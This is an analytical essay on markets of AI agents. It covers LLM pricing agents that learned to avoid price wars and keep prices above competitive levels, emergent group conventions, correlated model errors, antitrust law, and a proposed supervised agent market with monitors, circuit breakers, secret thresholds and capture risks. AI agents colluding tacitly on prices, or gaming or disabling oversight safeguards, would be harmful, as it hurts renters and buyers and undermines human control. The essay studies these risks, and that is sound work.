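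WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports an allegation by North Carolina's attorney general that landlords used the program to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. If so, a renter who visited three of these flats at random would have about a 1 in 27 chance of finding all three priced by the software. Most renters could still reach a landlord who didn't use it, though that landlord might also charge more after seeing the neighbours' rents.

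### Pricing agents that cannot talk to each other

RealPage gave rivals a channel through which information could pass. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested whether pricing programs could keep prices high without such a channel. They simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. Customers tend to buy from the cheaper firm, and some buy nothing if both are expensive.

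With the settings they used, the competitive price, at which neither firm can earn more by changing its own price alone, is about $1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92. The profits per 100 potential customers are as follows.

| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| A charges $1.60, B charges $1.92 | $41 | $17 |

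Firm A gains $7 by undercutting B for one round. If B then drops to $1.47 and A has to follow, each earns $22 in that round instead of $34, so even one round of price war costs A more than it gained. Two firms that expect such a response can both stay at $1.92 without any agreement.

Calvano's firms used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, tries different prices and adjusts the scores according to the profits. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too, then returned to the higher price over several rounds.

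Firms may avoid these algorithms because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) therefore tests language models in the same kind of market, since they can set prices without special training. In the main experiment, two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Before each round, an agent could read both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a program. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars.

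The instructions ended in one of two ways. A "profit" ending told the agent to explore different strategies without undermining profitability. A "sales" ending allowed risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the profit ending, which brought the two firms' combined profit close to what a monopolist would earn. A shopkeeper could easily choose the profit ending without thinking about competition law.

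The sales ending worked by changing what the instructions emphasised, not by telling agents something they didn't know. When the researchers asked agents with the profit ending whether a lower price would sell more, the agents consistently said yes.

The agents' notes suggested a reason. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and most of these came from agents with the profit ending. When Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices than it had before. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about 4 cents on the scale above. The notes therefore affected the prices.

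The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports similar results with the newer model GPT-5.2, with unequal demand for the two products, and with firms that use different pricing agents. The simulated market is much simpler than a real one, and firms with many more competitors might find it harder to keep prices up.

This experiment exposes a gap in the RealPage settlement, which still lets the software use a landlord's own records and public data. Fish's agents needed only their own records and the rival's posted prices. A program that met every term of the settlement could still keep rents high if landlords' agents learned to avoid price wars.

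### A preference that no single agent showed

Fish and colleagues found fears of price wars in their agents' notes, but sometimes inspecting each agent would reveal nothing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), later published in *Science Advances*, 24 copies of a model played a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five games and were not told that they belonged to a group.

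With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, though by chance alone each letter would have been equally likely.

To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory, asked to choose 10,000 times, picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

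The imbalance appeared in the third game. Agents that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. As more agents chose M, others were more likely to match by choosing it, so the group tended to settle on M.

A regulator who tested one agent from each company before the agents interacted would have found no preference. The regulator would have to test them together, and might need to repeat the test whenever a supplier updated the model.

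The researchers also added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to convert a settled group. The share needed varied by model and letter, from 2 per cent of the group (one agent among 48) in one case to 67 per cent in another. Someone with a few such agents might therefore change the habits of many that belong to others.

These results come from agents choosing letters, and every group ran on a single model. They therefore apply most directly to owners who all rent or download the same model. The researchers left groups with mixed models for future work.

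### Whether different models give different answers

Separate owners' agents may behave alike even if the owners choose different companies' models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, then used a program to score how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were 71 to 82 per cent similar on average. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81 per cent, and they shared whole phrases when asked to advertise an iPhone case. The researchers concluded that a group of different models may not be truly diverse.

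Those percentages are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated questions, which are close to zero. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared them with scores for answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. A typical pair of these scored 70 to 72 per cent, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs passed the 80 per cent mark that the original study treated as convergence. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because pairs in the original data passed that mark two to three times as often. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also repeat one another.

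Schaeffer and colleagues found that models often choose the same idea. When they asked 15 newer models to write a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. But changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied, so an owner who wants an unusual answer may only have to ask for one.

### How many independent judgements

Similar wording matters less to a business than similar mistakes. If a restaurant asks ten wholesalers for credit and their agents all refuse, it may conclude that it is a bad risk. Ten refusals are weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same errors. Statisticians have a formula for such cases, which they also use for surveys of neighbours who tend to answer alike:

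effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between their judgements, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. If each judgement has variance σ², the average of n correlated judgements has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent judgements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

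| Average correlation r | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding agents soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.6, the restaurant gets the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions, however many wholesalers it asks.

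Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, mostly by deciding whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent models would be expected to all fail together on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

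The two most closely correlated models, at 0.60, came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models marking other models' answers especially overrated those from the same provider. A wholesaler that switches AI suppliers may therefore gain some independence, but less than the change of brand suggests.

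People make correlated mistakes too. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on these tasks, about twice as many as the models. The estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable.

The formula assumes that all agents have equal weight and are equally reliable, and it uses one average correlation for all the pairs. Suppose nine of the ten wholesalers use identical agents and the tenth uses one that is completely independent. The average correlation is 0.8, and the formula gives 1.2, even though the restaurant has heard two separate opinions, because the nine identical agents dominate the average. The effective number of controllers, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, is also 1.2, because both measures treat a bloc of identical agents in the same way.

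A measured correlation may also not hold on a new task. Agents that judge sentences alike might price plates differently if their owners gave them different costs and goals. Agents can also agree because they are right. If the price of porcelain doubles, ten wholesalers will all raise their prices, whether or not their agents share a flaw. Anyone who applies the formula to prices first has to remove the effect of such common causes. Kohli tried to do this by comparing questions of similar difficulty, and found that difficulty explained little of the correlation.

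### When American law counts several firms as one

The formula does not show who could order whom. Courts consider something closer to that question under US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement needs at least two parties, so a court applying Section 1 has to determine whether it is dealing with one actor or several. Section 2 bans monopolisation, which one firm can commit alone.

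In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they share the same interests and the parent can control the subsidiary at any time. By the same reasoning, copies of a model working inside one firm would count as one actor.

The National Football League teams in *American Needle* (2010) licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, which gave Reebok the exclusive right to make hats with the logos. A hat maker that lost its licence sued. The teams argued that they were a single actor when they licensed together. The Court disagreed, finding that the arrangement joined independent centres of decision-making because each team had its own owner and interests and competed with the others. It sent the case back without deciding whether the exclusive licence was lawful.

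Under these tests, two wholesalers that use the same model are still two actors, so an agreement between them can be illegal, but they have not necessarily made one. US courts generally allow a firm to watch a rival's prices and follow them on its own initiative. If Fish's two agents had worked for real shops, their owners would not have agreed on anything and might not have known why prices were high. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not. A cautious shopkeeper could get the same answer and still end up with an agent that avoids price wars.

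Contracts with a shared vendor can take the place of the missing agreement among competitors. The government's case against RealPage relied on the company's separate contracts with each landlord and the claim that all the landlords knew what the software was for, so it did not need to show that they had made a deal with one another. A supplier of general language models is in a different position if it keeps customers' data apart and does not offer to align their prices. It would look more like RealPage if it trained its models on the confidential pricing requests of competing shops. Fish and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by keeping the agents' requests out of training, but left open whether it could happen elsewhere.

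Officials have begun to warn companies that ignorance may not protect them. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Whether similar agents make one power

The case for counting separate owners as one is strongest from the position of someone who deals with their agents. A restaurant that gets the same price and the same refusal from every wholesaler's agent can't gain anything by switching or threatening to switch, even though the wholesalers have separate owners.

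Similar agents also fail together. Suppose the ten wholesalers that sell plates to a city's restaurants each use an agent with a 5 per cent chance of falling for a new kind of forged order. If the agents are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will be fooled, but the chance that all ten will be is practically zero. If the agents are identical, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten wholesalers will ship plates to a thief, and otherwise none will. The average loss is the same in both cases, but when identical agents are fooled, the restaurants have nobody else to buy from. An attacker also needs to find only one weakness to fool them all.

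The supplier also gains influence, since it can change how all its customers' agents behave with one update. RealPage's alleged guardrails show how a vendor could use this influence deliberately, moving competing landlords' rents in the same direction without owning any of their buildings.

The opposing argument is that the owners' interests still conflict. Each wholesaler would like the others to keep prices high while it quietly undercuts them, as firm A did for its extra $7. No wholesaler can order another to give up a customer, and if one goes bankrupt the others may be pleased. Ten firms with similar agents can drift into high prices, but they can jointly sue a competitor or support a candidate only if people from those firms agree to do it. A single company can order its ten branches to do all of this.

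Owners can also change what they use. Greystar, one of the largest American landlords, agreed to stop setting rents with RealPage as part of a $7 million settlement with several states, WSOC-TV reported. It did so under legal pressure, but it did not have to give up its buildings or tenants. Owners of language-model agents can change the agents' instructions even more easily, and the Fish experiment suggests that a few sentences can make a large difference to prices.

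So the landlords remained separate powers in the sense that matters for multipolarity, because each could still pursue its own aims and refuse the others. If they could also reject RealPage's recommendations and leave, RealPage could not direct them as an owner directs its branches. But if the program set rents automatically and landlords could not afford to replace it, RealPage would control what competing owners charge, and separate ownership would not protect the landlords or their tenants from its decisions.

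Owners' freedom to change their agents protects against some kinds of similarity better than others. A wholesaler whose agent keeps accepting forged orders loses money, so it has good reason to find one that makes different mistakes. But a landlord has no reason to replace an agent that makes more money by avoiding price wars. Renters pay for that similarity, so someone other than the landlords needs to look for it. Using the approach of Fish and colleagues, a competition authority could run landlords' pricing agents against one another in a simulated market and check how far rents rise above the competitive level.

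## A proposed market for AI agents and who would run it

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that AI agents deal with one another inside a controlled market. Supervision there would be continuous, whereas a competition authority that tested pricing agents in a simulated market would learn only how they behaved during the test. The market's operator would know who owns each agent, record what it does and shut it out if it breaks the rules. Tomašev and colleagues describe these powers in some detail but say much less about who would hold them.

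### How narrow agents could add up to a general one

They want such a market because of the patchwork AGI hypothesis, the idea that artificial general intelligence may first arise from many narrower agents working together, not from one model. In their example, someone wants a report on a company's finances. One agent takes the order and assigns the parts. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone. If groups of agents could do this across enough kinds of work, together they would meet the definition of AGI even though no single agent did.

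The economic argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a day, and a frontier model costs $2 per task while a specialised agent costs 10 cents. If specialists can handle 950 of the tasks, the firm pays $195 a day instead of $2,000. This gives developers a reason to build specialists, and programs that send each task to the cheapest agent able to do it. There might still be many agents without many owners, since one company could own all the specialists and the program that chooses among them.

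The agent that hands out the work, called an orchestrator, has the power to direct because it decides who does each part and what reaches the customer. It can also deny an agent work by never choosing it. Tomašev and colleagues think a better orchestrator could make general capability appear suddenly by combining existing skills. They also allow that this capability could emerge gradually, or without an orchestrator if agents find and hire one another directly. Some of the hired specialists could be people doing physical jobs or narrow expert tasks while the agents set the goals.

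Because no single system would pass a test for general intelligence, a patchwork could arrive unnoticed. To detect one, the researchers would look for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of data.

Some of their evidence is now dated. They noted that most models could not sustain software tasks that take a skilled person more than three hours, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put one model's limit at 16 hours or more. If single models keep improving at this rate, one of them could become general before any patchwork does. The argument from cost would still hold, since the firm with 950 easy tasks would keep buying cheap agents, and those agents would still need rules for dealing with one another.

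### Four layers of safeguards

The proposal has four layers. The first is the design of the market, including its entry rules, fees and the gateways through which agents reach the outside world. The second is a minimum standard for each agent, which must resist malicious instructions hidden in other agents' messages and stop when an authorised person tells it to. The third is monitoring by software and certified human overseers. The fourth is outside the market and consists of liability law, insurance, technical standards and international agreements.

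The researchers expect each layer to fail sometimes, so they rely on the others to catch what it misses. If each layer missed one dangerous act in ten, and their failures were unrelated, all four together would miss one in 10,000. But if a single organisation ran the first three layers and someone corrupted it, only the law would remain, and one dangerous act in ten would get through.

### Powers to stop and powers to direct

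Markets run by software can go wrong faster than people can react. Baronchelli recalls that in 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs responded to each other's prices until a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, was on sale for about $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Several of the proposed safeguards are meant to interrupt such spirals.

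| Safeguard | What the operator does | Power it confers |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity directory** | Admits only agents whose owners have proved their legal identity | To stop, by refusing or deleting an entry |
| **Reputation and revocation** | Cancels the credentials of an agent that breaches trust and freezes its deposit | To stop |
| **Circuit breakers** | Slows or halts agents when trading speeds up abnormally or one group hoards resources | To stop |
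| **Capability limits** | Separates types of agent, and isolates or rations any that grow too capable | To stop, and to decide which skills can combine |
| **Market-wide halt** | Pauses all non-essential activity | To stop everyone |
| **Fees and rewards** | Charges for harmful behaviour and pays for good behaviour | To direct, within limits |

The directory would give each agent a cryptographic key, which lets others check that a message comes from that agent. Every key, including those of agents created by other agents, would be linked to a person or company. Such a directory would have shown how few people owned Moltbook's agents. A regulator could use it to calculate the effective number of owners, though a company could still hide its ownership by using several legal entities.

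Capability limits would put agents in separate sub-markets. An agent that runs code could not directly call one that reads databases, and would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway. If an agent began creating new agents unusually fast, the software could isolate it and cap its computing power. Whoever drew these boundaries would influence which patchworks could form.

Fees are the operator's closest equivalent to a manager's power over staff. Suppose many agents share a database, and one of them fills it with text that is 95 per cent the same as its existing contents. The other agents' searches would become slower and less accurate, so the operator would charge that agent a high fee and charge little for new, verified information. Tomašev and colleagues also want the market to reward agents for following set principles as well as for making a profit. Whoever wrote those principles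 would partly decide what every owner's agent tried to achieve.

Like a supplier, the operator could also direct owners by threatening to cut them off. But Tomašev and colleagues want some thresholds to be secret and to change, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Owners who don't know the thresholds would have to stay well below them, and might give up lawful trades that the operator could find suspicious.

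### The wholesaler's agent is suspended

Suppose a restaurant supply wholesaler sends a buying agent into the market with a deposit of £20,000. On a Friday evening a large porcelain factory burns down. Within minutes, the wholesaler's agent and nine competitors' agents are asking for quotes and raising their offers. The market's software wrongly flags the pattern as collusion. It cancels the agent's credentials, freezes the deposit and marks the agent's past trades for investigation, so the wholesaler can't order plates on Saturday.

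The software made the decision, using a threshold the operator's staff had chosen. Tomašev and colleagues call for a safe way to restart an agent if an analysis finds the interruption was unwarranted, but they don't say who would do the analysis or how soon. An "independent AI overseer" would judge whether the agent had been malicious or negligent. If it had, the deposit would go to whoever was harmed or to an insurance pool.

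Several independent bodies of human overseers could also investigate and intervene, though nothing would oblige them to take up the wholesaler's case. The proposal gives owners no right of appeal and does not settle whose decision prevails if the operator, the AI overseer and a human overseer disagree. The wholesaler might persuade a court with jurisdiction over the operator to order reinstatement, but the wholesaler could run out of plates first. Secret thresholds would make any appeal harder, because the wholesaler could not argue that it had stayed below a limit it did not know.

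Review matters because even accurate software would suspend many harmless agents. If 100 agents in a market of a million were dangerous, and the software caught 99 of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless agents, it would suspend about 1,100 agents, of which about 1,000 would be harmless.

The wholesaler could move to another market if there was one. But Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe haven for misaligned agents. If markets honoured one another's bans to achieve this, a mistaken ban in one market would apply in the others too.

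### When someone captures the operator

Tomašev and colleagues warn that their own design creates this danger. Some of the enforcement has to be central, and the more central it is, the more an attacker gains by taking it over. They say powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself could disable or bypass the safeguards, or use them as weapons.

If a company that sells buying agents gained control of the operator, it could hurt its rivals without banning them by lowering the thresholds for their agents, so that the software slowed those agents down whenever trade was busy. The rivals would not find out, because the thresholds would be kept secret to stop dangerous agents from gaming them.

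The proposal includes measures to prevent any agent, orchestrator, owner or group of agents from gathering an outsized share of the market's power and computing. Monitors would flag those that seek too much power, using methods adapted from research on powerful people in social networks, and the researchers suggest taxing excessive accumulation. They do not specify a threshold for excess, a tax rate or a rule for deciding whether two owners count as one group. The limits apply to the market's participants, while the operator would enforce them.

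For the operator, the paper calls only for "robust socio-technical solutions" that would keep the governors "accountable and incorruptible". It concedes that many of its measures still need development and presents itself as a call to action. That is fair for a market that doesn't yet exist, but the paper doesn't explain how to hold the operator accountable, which decides whether the owners keep any independence.

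The researchers borrow one idea that would spread some of the power. Governments could license private auditors and insurers, who would compete to certify agents and check that they meet public safety goals. An owner turned down by one insurer could try another, so no single company would control entry. But owners would also be tempted to seek the most lenient auditor. The researchers worry about a similar race between agents, since those that skip safety checks save time and money and can charge less. They hope buyers would pay extra for certified agents.

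### Dividing the operator's powers

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, addresses a different problem, that in many existing systems the same agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan's design divides these jobs among three branches, as some constitutions divide the powers of the state. One branch sets the rules and limits of a task, a second carries it out on sealed hardware, and a third checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. For the wholesaler, the first branch might set a spending limit and a list of approved suppliers, an agent would place the order, and a separate checker would confirm that the order met both conditions before any money moved.

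Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, usually runs by token vote, like those Pahari and colleagues studied. The proposal goes further than that of Tomašev and colleagues because it names a body to settle disputes and schedules routine checks before harm occurs. Ruan also claims that the design prevents capture by placing overseers in different institutions from those they oversee.

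Two institutions are independent only if different people control them. Ruan's branches all depend on one blockchain and one token, $NETX, and Ruan works at the foundation behind it. If voting power depended on token holdings, a buyer with enough tokens could gain control over every branch. This is plausible because a few holders have most of the votes in many DAOs. Ruan admits that more work is needed to establish when all participants would have reason to accept a DAO's rulings. The main example, settling cross-border payments, exists only as a design, and the paper has not had formal peer review.

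Baronchelli thinks a few platforms will probably each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Amazon and Meta already behave somewhat like this over Muse, though either could still go to court. Baronchelli prefers dividing powers among different institutions, as markets do, to the single sovereign that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes saw as the cure for disorder.

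Baronchelli takes from Hobbes the idea that a person who authorises someone else to act is bound by what that representative agrees. This covers each deal an agent makes. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, going prices and standard terms emerge that nobody authorised. He therefore asks whether a person harmed by such an outcome can reach someone with the authority to put it right. The suspended wholesaler can't be sure of reaching such a person. Renters would be in a worse position than the wholesaler if landlords' agents had learned to avoid price wars, since there might be no wrongful act to complain about.

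Financial markets divide power among several bodies. An exchange can halt trading, a clearing house holds the traders' deposits, a regulator supervises both, and a court can overturn the regulator's decisions. A market for agents could do the same, with one body keeping the directory, another holding the deposits, and a third hearing appeals.

Dividing the powers doesn't help if each body can ban an agent by itself. Suppose three bodies each wrongly ban 1 per cent of honest agents a year and catch 90 per cent of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If any one of them can impose a ban, an honest agent has about a 3 per cent chance of being wrongly banned in a year, and one dangerous agent in 1,000 is missed. If two have to agree, the chance of a wrongful ban falls to about 0.03 per cent, but 28 dangerous agents in 1,000 are missed. A sensible rule might let one body impose a short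 suspension but require two for a permanent ban.

### Who governs MCP and A2A

Nobody runs a market like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe, but agents already rely on shared rules for communicating. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and databases. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers find one another and hand over work. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Tomašev and colleagues think such protocols may contribute as much to a patchwork AGI as the agents' own skills do. They warn that if connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

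Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and the new foundation took on MCP from Anthropic at the start and A2A in August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says this neutral governance protects the standard from "single-vendor constraints" and lets the community shape its future.

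The claim of neutrality is better supported for the foundation than for MCP. The foundation reported 305 member organisations in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). Nalley's *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) explains that the foundation's Technical Committee, which reviews new projects, has one seat for each of the eight top-tier members. These are Anthropic, Microsoft, Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and Amazon's cloud business. If each has one vote and a majority decides, at least five must agree to control a decision. That is a small group out of 305, but its members compete with one another.

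A2A also had a committee of eight companies before it moved, according to *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*. Three of them, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, are also on the foundation's committee.

Individuals hold the seats that govern the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's governance rules, two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove the Core Maintainers who steer the project. MCP's *contributor ladder* gives them the role for life, and if one of them leaves, the other chooses the successor. They could keep the role if they changed employer, and an arm of the Linux Foundation has to approve changes to the governance rules. Even so, both work for Anthropic, and they have the final say on a standard that Anthropic's rivals also use.

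Their power is much narrower than a market operator's because it covers only the text of the standard. They can block a change to MCP but can't switch off an agent that uses it or read the agent's messages. The licence is open, so dissatisfied companies could publish their own version, but it would be useful only if others adopted it.

A2A also offers an alternative to a central directory. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), the protocol's first stable version includes signed cards, which let one agent check another's identity cryptographically. In principle, owners can sign their own agents' cards, so no one could expel an agent from the whole network. The wholesaler's agent would lose only the suppliers that refused it. But a dangerous agent would also keep working until everyone it dealt with had noticed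 the danger.

The foundation has a working group on identity and trust, whose work could lead to a more central system. If it did, the companies that run the foundation would be obvious candidates to operate the directory. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have already built A2A into their clouds, where each can cut off the agents it hosts.

### What an overseer would add and take away

An overseer could see or do things that no single owner can. It could notice that ten landlords' agents had stopped competing, trace a forged order back through a chain of five agents to the person who started it, and pause a price spiral within seconds. Common entry rules could also help small owners, because a start-up that Walmart has no reason to sign a deal with could send its agent into the market on the same terms as Meta's.

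If a patchwork AGI did emerge and turn dangerous, an overseer might be the only one able to stop it. With signed cards alone, thousands of owners would have to recognise the danger and cut off the right agents at about the same time. The more likely someone thinks such a patchwork is, the stronger their reason to accept a central power to halt the market despite the risk of capture.

In return, every owner would depend on someone who could stop them all, so the market would not be multipolar. The more of their business owners moved into the market, the more independence they would lose. A wholesaler that still took orders by phone could survive a month's suspension, while one that had moved all its buying and selling into the market probably could not.

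A time limit would reduce the loss without giving up much speed. The operator could halt any agent at once, but the halt would expire after 24 hours unless a separate body, with its own staff and funding, had reviewed the evidence and confirmed it. A captured operator might suspend the same rival again the next day, so a second halt within a month would need the other body's consent before it began. The operator could still damage a business in one day, particularly on a Friday before a holiday, and would have to pay compensation if the other body found the halt unjustified.
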